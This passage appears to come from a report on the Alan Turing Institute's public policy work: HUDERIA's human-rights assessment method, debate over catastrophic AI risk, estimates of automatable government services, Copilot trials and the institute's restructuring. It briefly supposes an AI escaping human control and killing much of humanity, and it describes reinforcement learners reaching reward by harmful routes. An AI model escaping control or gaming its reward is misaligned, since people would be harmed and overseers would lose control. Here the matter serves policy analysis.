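Leslie's most ambitious project was for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union. One of its committees asked the Alan Turing Institute for a way to assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In response, the institute submitted its *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* in September 2021. Leslie became a specialist adviser to the successor committee in 2022 and led the writing of the final method, HUDERIA, which the committee adopted on 28 November 2024.

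The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the work into four elements. An invented example illustrates how they fit together. The benefits agency handles 200,000 claims a year, of which 4,000 are fraudulent. The tool flags 10,000 claims, 2,000 of them fraudulent. The other 8,000 are honest, and those claimants go six weeks without money while staff check their claims.

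In the context-based risk analysis, the agency first writes down the tool's purpose, its data, how far humans are involved and whom it affects. It then looks for risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm more likely, in the tool's application, design and deployment. The application affects the income of poor people across a whole country. The design relies on training data from past investigations, which concentrated on single parents. In deployment, busy staff might treat a flag as proof.

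Next, the agency lists the rights at stake, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and makes a first estimate of how serious and how likely each harm is. If the risks are negligible, the assessment can end there, and if the tool is incompatible with human rights, the agency should abandon it. To help it decide, the agency answers the "zero questions", which include whether an existing method would work better, whether the data are good enough and whether there are enough staff to manage the risks. The agency might find that matching claims against tax records catches most of the fraud, in which case it doesn't need the tool. Suppose instead that matching catches little, and the agency carries on.

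**Stakeholder engagement.** The agency identifies the people most at risk and those with least influence over the design. Its staff then consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice, a step called "positionality reflection". A team that has never lived on benefits might consider a six-week delay an inconvenience. After setting objectives and choosing a method, the agency talks to claimants, perhaps through advice charities, and learns that three weeks without money already puts many behind on rent. Agencies may skip this element, but in this case they would miss the most important fact, that claimants fall behind on rent so soon.

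**Risk and impact assessment.** With this information, the agency works out how each harm would come about and returns to its first estimates.

| Variable | What it measures | The fraud tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Seriousness of the harm | Six weeks without income, and for some people eviction |
| Scope | Number of people and length of time | 8,000 honest claimants a year, with single parents over-represented |
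| Reversibility | How far people can get back to where they were | Back pay restores the money but not a lost home |
| Probability | Likelihood of the harm | Certain for the delay, and 1 in 50 for eviction |

At 1 in 50, the tool would cause 160 honest claimants to lose their homes every year. HUDERIA has no set formula for combining the four variables. An agency can use a numerical score, a matrix or its own judgement, so two agencies could assess the same tool and reach different conclusions.

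In its mitigation plan, the agency should try first to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, then to restore the people affected, and only then to compensate them. It could avoid most of the harm by continuing payments during the check, and reduce the rest by removing variables that stand in for single parenthood. Back pay would restore some people, and those who lost a home would receive compensation. Continuing payments, the best of these measures, requires no change to the software, which supports Leslie's view that teams should assess the institution along with the model. The plan also names who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, tells claimants how to seek a remedy.

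The agency repeats the review for as long as it uses the tool, because a change in benefit rules or claimants' behaviour could make the original training data misleading.

### Does it bind anyone?

HUDERIA is not legally binding. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, will require the states that join it to manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They may use all or part of HUDERIA to do so, or use something else. The Council of Europe says HUDERIA is not an aid to interpreting the treaty either.

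The treaty isn't in force either. By October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The UK and the United States had signed in September 2024. The treaty takes effect three months or slightly more after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so all three of those ratifications are still missing.

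One objection to voluntary guidance is that it changes little, because the agencies that most need it are the least likely to follow it. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues made a similar criticism in *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, arguing that the voluntary commitments from the 2023 AI Safety Summit were far too weak for the problem. A government can order its departments to follow Leslie's own guidance, whereas a company can usually drop a voluntary promise, but the guidance has this advantage only if the government gives the order.

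HUDERIA may also be too much work. The Council of Europe uses triage to reduce the work, letting agencies skip the later elements for low-risk systems. But an agency has to do most of the first element to learn that its system is low-risk, and the supporting lists for that element alone run to more than 20 pages. Users can pick from the lists, but a small local council without a human rights lawyer may not know what it can safely leave out. In April 2026 the Council of Europe had not yet written the detailed questions for stakeholder engagement or the guidance on who is responsible for what, which are probably the areas where a small organisation would need the most help.

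There is little evidence that governments have used the guidance. The Council of Europe launched a HUDERIA training academy and online platform in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025). These make HUDERIA easier to adopt but don't show that anyone has adopted it. For the group's wider ethics work, The Alan Turing Institute cites a data charter that Camden council in London developed with residents, workshops with Greater Manchester, and an ethics review of machine learning in children's social care. These examples suggest demand from public bodies. Better evidence would be an agency that changed or dropped a system after an assessment, but neither the Turing's list of impacts nor the HUDERIA launch includes such a case.

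### Catastrophic risk

Leslie's writing on generative AI is mostly about power. According to Queen Mary University of London, he describes the technology's sudden spread as a "future shock", borrowing the title of Alvin Toffler's 1970 book. In an essay with a colleague, he argued that it caused an international policy crisis because public alarm grew while governments lacked effective rules to respond with. They had left data protection and copyright law poorly enforced, and their regulators lacked expertise. A few companies controlled the data, computing power and skills, and could set the pace for everyone else. Leslie and colleagues concluded that who controls the most advanced AI, and who benefits, are deeper questions than unforeseen capabilities or testing before release.

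Margetts has said less on the subject. In a 2025 interview, *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, Pearson asked her what Alan Turing would have made of today's AI. She guessed that he would find the more extreme talk of AI utopia and dystopia "completely muddying", and would rather see AI applied to specific problems, as he had applied machines to the Enigma code. She is also a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, alongside Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Because she advises the report, its citation of Hackenburg's persuasion research is slightly weaker evidence of the group's reach.

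Those who put catastrophe first have a good answer to Leslie. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that existing rules deal piecemeal with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy and miss the threat to human survival. HUDERIA's own variables support this argument. If an AI system escaped human control and killed much of humanity, the harm would be irreversible and of the greatest possible scale and scope, so even a small probability should put it near the top of any list of risks. Restoration and compensation would be impossible, and there might be no later review to learn from the mistake. The developers of the most powerful models would have to assess them before release, and probably during training, because the benefits agency could not prevent such a disaster by assessing its own fraud tool.

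Leslie's side can reply that claimants are losing money now, while nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, and that attention is limited. There is some evidence that talk of catastrophe redirects policy. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) found that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived threat to humanity, but that doesn't mean the change was a mistake.

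Leslie is right that a handful of companies have too much say over the technology, but that doesn't make testing a shallower concern. A developer under perfect democratic control would still need to know whether its system would do what people wanted. In his 2019 guide, Leslie recognised a small version of this problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Such a system may find a way to the reward that harms people, and he recommended simulations, constant monitoring and a means of shutting it down. People who fear catastrophe expect the same fault in far more capable systems. The two camps disagree mainly about how likely that is and what to work on first, and binding rules for the largest developers would serve both.

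### Leslie's contribution and the programme's

Before he joined the Turing, Leslie taught at Harvard, Yale and Princeton, where he took part in a 2017–18 project on ethical dilemmas in governing AI, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie*. He studies whether people's usual moral categories are adequate for technologies whose effects reach across the planet and far into the future, such as AI and geoengineering. That interest shows in the 2019 guide, where he asks civil servants to consider future generations and the biosphere, an unusual request in a manual for government software projects.

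He is the guide's only named author, so the ideas are his rather than Margetts's. Her programme paid for all the work on it and gave him partners in government who could make it official. The Turing's standing as a national institute probably also helped win the Council of Europe's commission. The programme deserves less credit for bringing in the Information Commissioner's Office, because the Turing was already working with the regulator when the programme began.

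Leslie is now professor of ethics, technology and society at Queen Mary University of London. His undated profile there also lists him as the Turing's director of ethics and responsible innovation research, but it may predate the changes at the institute in 2025 and 2026.

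## AI in public services and the move from the Turing to LSE, 2018–2026

A year after founding the Public Policy Programme, Margetts wrote *Rethink government with AI* (2019) with Dorobantu. The article, published in *Nature*, urged policymakers to use data to make public services responsive, efficient and fair. Businesses were already well ahead. Amazon, for instance, predicted what customers in a region would order and sent the goods to a hub there before anyone had bought them. Margetts and Dorobantu thought governments had been slow to apply AI to their own vast records. In slides for a talk with a similar title, Dorobantu (2022) listed possible uses, such as intervening early for children at risk, preventing traffic deaths and tailoring education to each child.

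The argument extends the idea, from digital era governance, that divided services should be reunited. AI might use the records that digital services build up to spot a need before anyone applies for help. That depends on bringing the services together first, because a school, a hospital and a housing office with separate records may each see only part of a family's trouble.

Wrong predictions usually matter more in government than in retail. A bad prediction at Amazon might put a parcel in the wrong warehouse, but a council that wrongly marks parents as a danger to their children can do lasting damage. Margetts (2022), in *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, accepted that AI poses greater ethical problems than earlier digital technology, and discussed how governments might develop their own AI to protect fairness and accountability. She later told Pearson that people can scrutinise the rules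 in older rule-based systems, whereas a system that learns from data is "like a black box".

According to LSE (2025), the programme grew to more than 55 full-time researchers and worked with over 100 public bodies, from the United Nations and the World Bank to local councils. LSE also called it the world's largest research programme on AI for the public sector, but it did so while announcing Dorobantu's appointment and offered no comparison with other programmes. Dorobantu had earlier worked on Google's business strategy in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and had co-founded Aurora Energy Research, which analyses power markets.

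### How much could government automate?

*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) contains the programme's most concrete estimate of what AI could save. Vincent Straub designed the scoring and did the analysis. Bright, then at the Turing, helped build the model that filled gaps in the data, and Margetts was the last author.

The team could find no official public list of government services, so they started from one that civil servants maintain themselves, which covered 377 services run by 57 central government organisations. The government's public record of how often people used each service stopped in 2017, and the researchers found figures for only 118 services. They estimated the rest from the type of service and the number of visits to its web page. The estimates affect the total relatively little, because the services with real figures account for 866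 million of the 965 million transactions a year. One service, which checks whether a vehicle is taxed, accounts for more than 600 million.

Straub and colleagues found 201 services that require a decision by an official, such as issuing a passport, with 143 million transactions a year. They did not count services that require no such decision, such as checking a vehicle's tax.

To score a service, a researcher read its web page, followed the application through and worked out what officials would have to do to process it. The researcher then matched this work to tasks from an international list of 193. Some tasks are routine, such as filing a form or checking that information is accurate, and others need judgement or dealing with people. The score is the share of tasks that are routine, and a service with 0.75 or more counts as highly automatable. If issuing a fishing licence involved eight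 tasks, six of them routine, the service would score 0.75, just enough to qualify.

On this measure, 149 of the 201 services were highly automatable, and they handled 84 per cent of the 143 million transactions. The researchers then asked how much saving one minute per transaction would be worth.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automatable transactions | 143 million × 0.84 | 120 million a year |
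| Time saved at one minute each | 120 million ÷ 60 | 2 million hours |
| One full-time working year | 36.4 hours × 46.5 weeks | about 1,690 hours |
| Years of work saved | 2 million ÷ 1,690 | about 1,200 |

The one-minute saving is an assumption, and nobody timed officials with and without AI. If the saving were ten minutes, the total would be 12,000 years of work. The central estimate of 1,200 years is also small for the government, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the work that about 500,000 civil servants do in a year.

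The study counts every task equally, however long it takes, so the 84 per cent is not the share of the work that AI could do. If each routine task in the fishing licence example took one minute and each of the other two took ten, the routine tasks would take only 6 of the 26 minutes.

A bigger problem is that the scoring method comes from research on computerisation in general, where the question was what work programmers could reduce to explicit rules. Straub and colleagues had no measure of how much of this work government had already automated. Some of the 120 million transactions may take almost no staff time today, and others may need only better ordinary software. The researchers also worked from web pages, without help from the officials who run the services.

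In other ways the study understates the opportunity. It leaves out the health service, the police and local councils, and counts only the transactions that start a service. For example, it includes about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but not the continuing work on almost 1.4 million existing claims. The team also looked at 20 of the less routine services and judged that generative AI had medium potential in 14 of them and high potential in one.

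Automating routine work is a more modest aim than the one in the *Nature* article. Margetts, Dorobantu and Ben MacArthur argued in *Resilient government requires data science reform* that AI in government should do things people can't, not just speed up what they already do well. Predicting which children are at risk might meet that test, but processing licence applications faster wouldn't.

### What the Copilot trials found

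Evidence about actual time savings comes mainly from trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses large language models inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest trial. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) evaluated its own trial, as did the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

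| Trial | Licences | Source of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government, late 2024 | 20,000 | Users' estimates of time saved | 26 minutes a day |
| Work and Pensions, 2024–25 | 3,549 | Survey answers from users and non-users | 19 minutes a day |
| Business and Trade, late 2024 | 1,000 | Users' diaries of individual tasks | Small savings on most tasks |

The cross-government figure of 26 minutes saved per person each working day comes from 7,115 survey responses in which people picked a range, such as "more than an hour". It is hard to judge how long a task would have taken without the tool, and there was no comparison group. If the figure is right, 20,000 people would save about 2 million hours in a year, as much as the transactions study estimated could be saved across 149 services.

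The Department for Work and Pensions' lower estimate is more credible because the department also surveyed 2,535 staff without Copilot as a comparison group and adjusted for differences in their jobs and enthusiasm for AI. However, the Copilot users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and every figure was self-reported.

The business department was the strictest in counting time saved. If a user threw away what Copilot produced, or did a task only because Copilot was there, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot than without it. The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement, though only six of them were interviewed.

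None of these trials directly tests the 84 per cent figure. Staff mostly used Copilot for emails, meetings and documents, whereas the transactions study concerns processing applications, and DWP left its frontline staff out of the trial. The trials also used AI from late 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

They do help explain why saving staff time may not save the taxpayer money. When software shortens every passport application by a minute, a manager can see the queue fall, but when a policy official finishes an email early, the time goes into other work. DWP's users said they spent it on tasks they considered more valuable, which may well be good for the department but doesn't reduce its costs. Users also have to check the output, and people in the business department's pilot reported that Copilot's output was sometimes made up.

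The estimate of 1,200 years of work also leaves out the cost of achieving those savings. Straub and colleagues found that government services come and go quickly, so a system built for one service could soon be obsolete. They advised automating procedures that many services share. Margetts similarly complained to Pearson that in the wider debate "the focus is always on the productivity gains" and not on the investment they need. She expects AI to take over parts of people's jobs more often than whole jobs, and thinks that freeing even a small share of doctors' and nurses' time from paperwork would be valuable.

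### The case against the Turing

By then the Turing, which housed the programme, was in serious trouble. Its critics' main complaint was that Britain's national AI institute had played almost no part in large language models, the most important development in AI. Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, made this complaint in *A New National Purpose* (2023), writing that the Turing's latest strategy made little or no mention of these models. They didn't think lack of money was the only reason, since EleutherAI, an open-source group, and Mila, a Canadian institute, had made progress on fairly low budgets. They proposed winding down the Turing's AI work and putting the money into a new laboratory for safe AI.

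*How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay that appeared on Alec Muffett's blog, draws on interviews with mostly anonymous insiders and blames the institute's problems on the universities that set it up. Academics kept their university posts and often worked at the Turing no more than a couple of days a week. The five founding universities dominated the board and received the institute's grants. In 2019 they paid in £5 million and got back £9.8 million. Many senior British computer scientists had made their names in other kinds of AI and doubted that deep learning, the method behind language models, would get much further. The essay contends that the institute made up for the lack of deep learning work with ethics documents that restated familiar problems. Alex Chalmers argued much the same in UnHerd (2025).

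The criticisms about money and governance apply to the whole institute. Independent reviewers also criticised its governance in 2024 but saw clear value in its work (Times Higher Education, *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’*, 2024). The criticism about part-time academics doesn't fit a programme with 55 full-time researchers very well, though Margetts herself kept her Oxford chair throughout.

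The essay directly attacks the policy work. It quotes a member of staff who considered the outputs among the "wooliest" imaginable, and it complains about unremarkable opinion surveys. The criticism has some merit, since at least four of the impacts that The Alan Turing Institute lists for the programme are survey findings, such as that 94 per cent of people in the UK had seen misinformation. But HateCheck, which gave developers a working test, was not woolly, nor was the transactions study, which produced a specific estimate that others can check.

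The essay's claim that nothing the institute published before early 2023 mentioned language models is wrong if taken literally, because Vidgen and Margetts were at the Turing when HateCheck tested models built from BERT in 2020. But those models only sorted posts into hateful and harmless. None of the programme's listed impacts from before 2023 concerns systems that could write fluently and answer questions, even though national newspapers had covered OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. The Turing's senior researchers replied that such models had taken the whole world by surprise. That would be a reasonable excuse for a hospital or a local council, but it is less reasonable for a programme meant to advise policymakers on AI.

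The institute's defenders mostly argued that the country needs this kind of work. Parallel Parliament's *Science and Innovation* (2025) records that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, praised the Turing's "enormously valuable track record" in May 2025 and asked whether it would still lead on AI ethics, regulation and standards. He argued in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) that Britain needs a body to give dispassionate advice on using AI ethically. A staff member told the magazine that a single focus was too narrow because AI is valuable for its use in so many areas. The defenders have a point about independent advice, since the companies that know most about AI also want to sell it to government. But this doesn't show that the Turing was giving good advice, or that only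 a national institute could.

### How the programme ended

The cuts began before ministers intervened. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter saying they had no confidence in the institute's leaders. In April 2025 its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the institute would continue 22 of its 104 projects, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. A month later Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that the Turing's priorities were health, the environment, defence and security, and fundamental AI, which left out public policy. Margetts left the programme in June.

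In July Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair. He wanted the institute to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", suggested changing its leadership, and made further government investment depend on the results. The institute agreed to do more defence work while keeping some research on health and the environment, according to The Stack. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September. Times Higher Education reported that the remaining leaders allegedly said at a staff meeting afterwards that ministers weren't interested in digital society and policy.

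Claridge (2025) reported in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* that the institute had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects by the end of October. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* attributes the transformation to Kyle's letter. But Girolami's April figures already implied that 82 projects would go, so the letter probably had more influence on what the institute did next than on how much it cut.

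Dorobantu had also left by September. On 3 September a member of the Lords asked for the government's view of the programme's "potential closure", given that both co-directors had gone. Vallance's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), said that the Turing was independent and was handling its reorganisation internally. He didn't mention the programme. His answer was accurate but incomplete. Ministers don't choose the institute's leaders or set its strategy, but Kyle had just shown how much influence they have over a body that relies on public money.

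UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, published a review of the institute over the Easter weekend of 2026. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the reviewers found clear evidence of scientific excellence but were not yet satisfied with the institute's value for money or its fit with national priorities. They recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and restoring outside scientific scrutiny. UKRI wanted a plan by September 2026. In its summary, UKRI didn't single out the policy work for praise or blame, but the new mission leaves little room for a programme like Margetts's.

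### Regrouping at LSE

Several of the programme's senior people have since moved to the LSE's Data Science Institute, where Margetts was already a visiting professor and senior adviser. Dorobantu became a professor in practice there in September 2025. In March 2026 LSE (2026) announced that Florian Ostmann and Chris Thomas had joined. Ostmann had directed the programme's research on AI governance and led its work on the AI Standards Hub, which helps people share knowledge and work together on technical standards for AI. Thomas had led a project on how ready regulators were for AI. LSE doesn't mention Bright in its announcements. He was still at the Turing when the transactions study came out in 2024.

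Margetts's own appointment followed in June. According to LSE (2026), she is to turn the Data Science Institute into a Global Institute for Technology and Society, with Dorobantu as co-director. The new institute will study how AI is changing society, bring social scientists into the development of AI, and use AI for social research. Ostmann and Thomas are to run its annual Global Forum on AI and the Social Sciences, produce an accompanying report called *State of AI and Society*, and expand its training for policymakers.

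At LSE the group depends less on what ministers want from a national AI institute, but it has given up the Turing's official standing, which probably helped it win work such as HUDERIA. *How not to build an AI Institute* argued that any number of think tanks could do the Turing's ethics work. The move will be a fair test of that claim, because the group now has to attract public bodies without a national institute's name.

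Margetts is also finishing her seventh book, *AI and Digital Era Governance*, on how digital change affects what governments can do, their place in society and their ability to cope with outside challenges.
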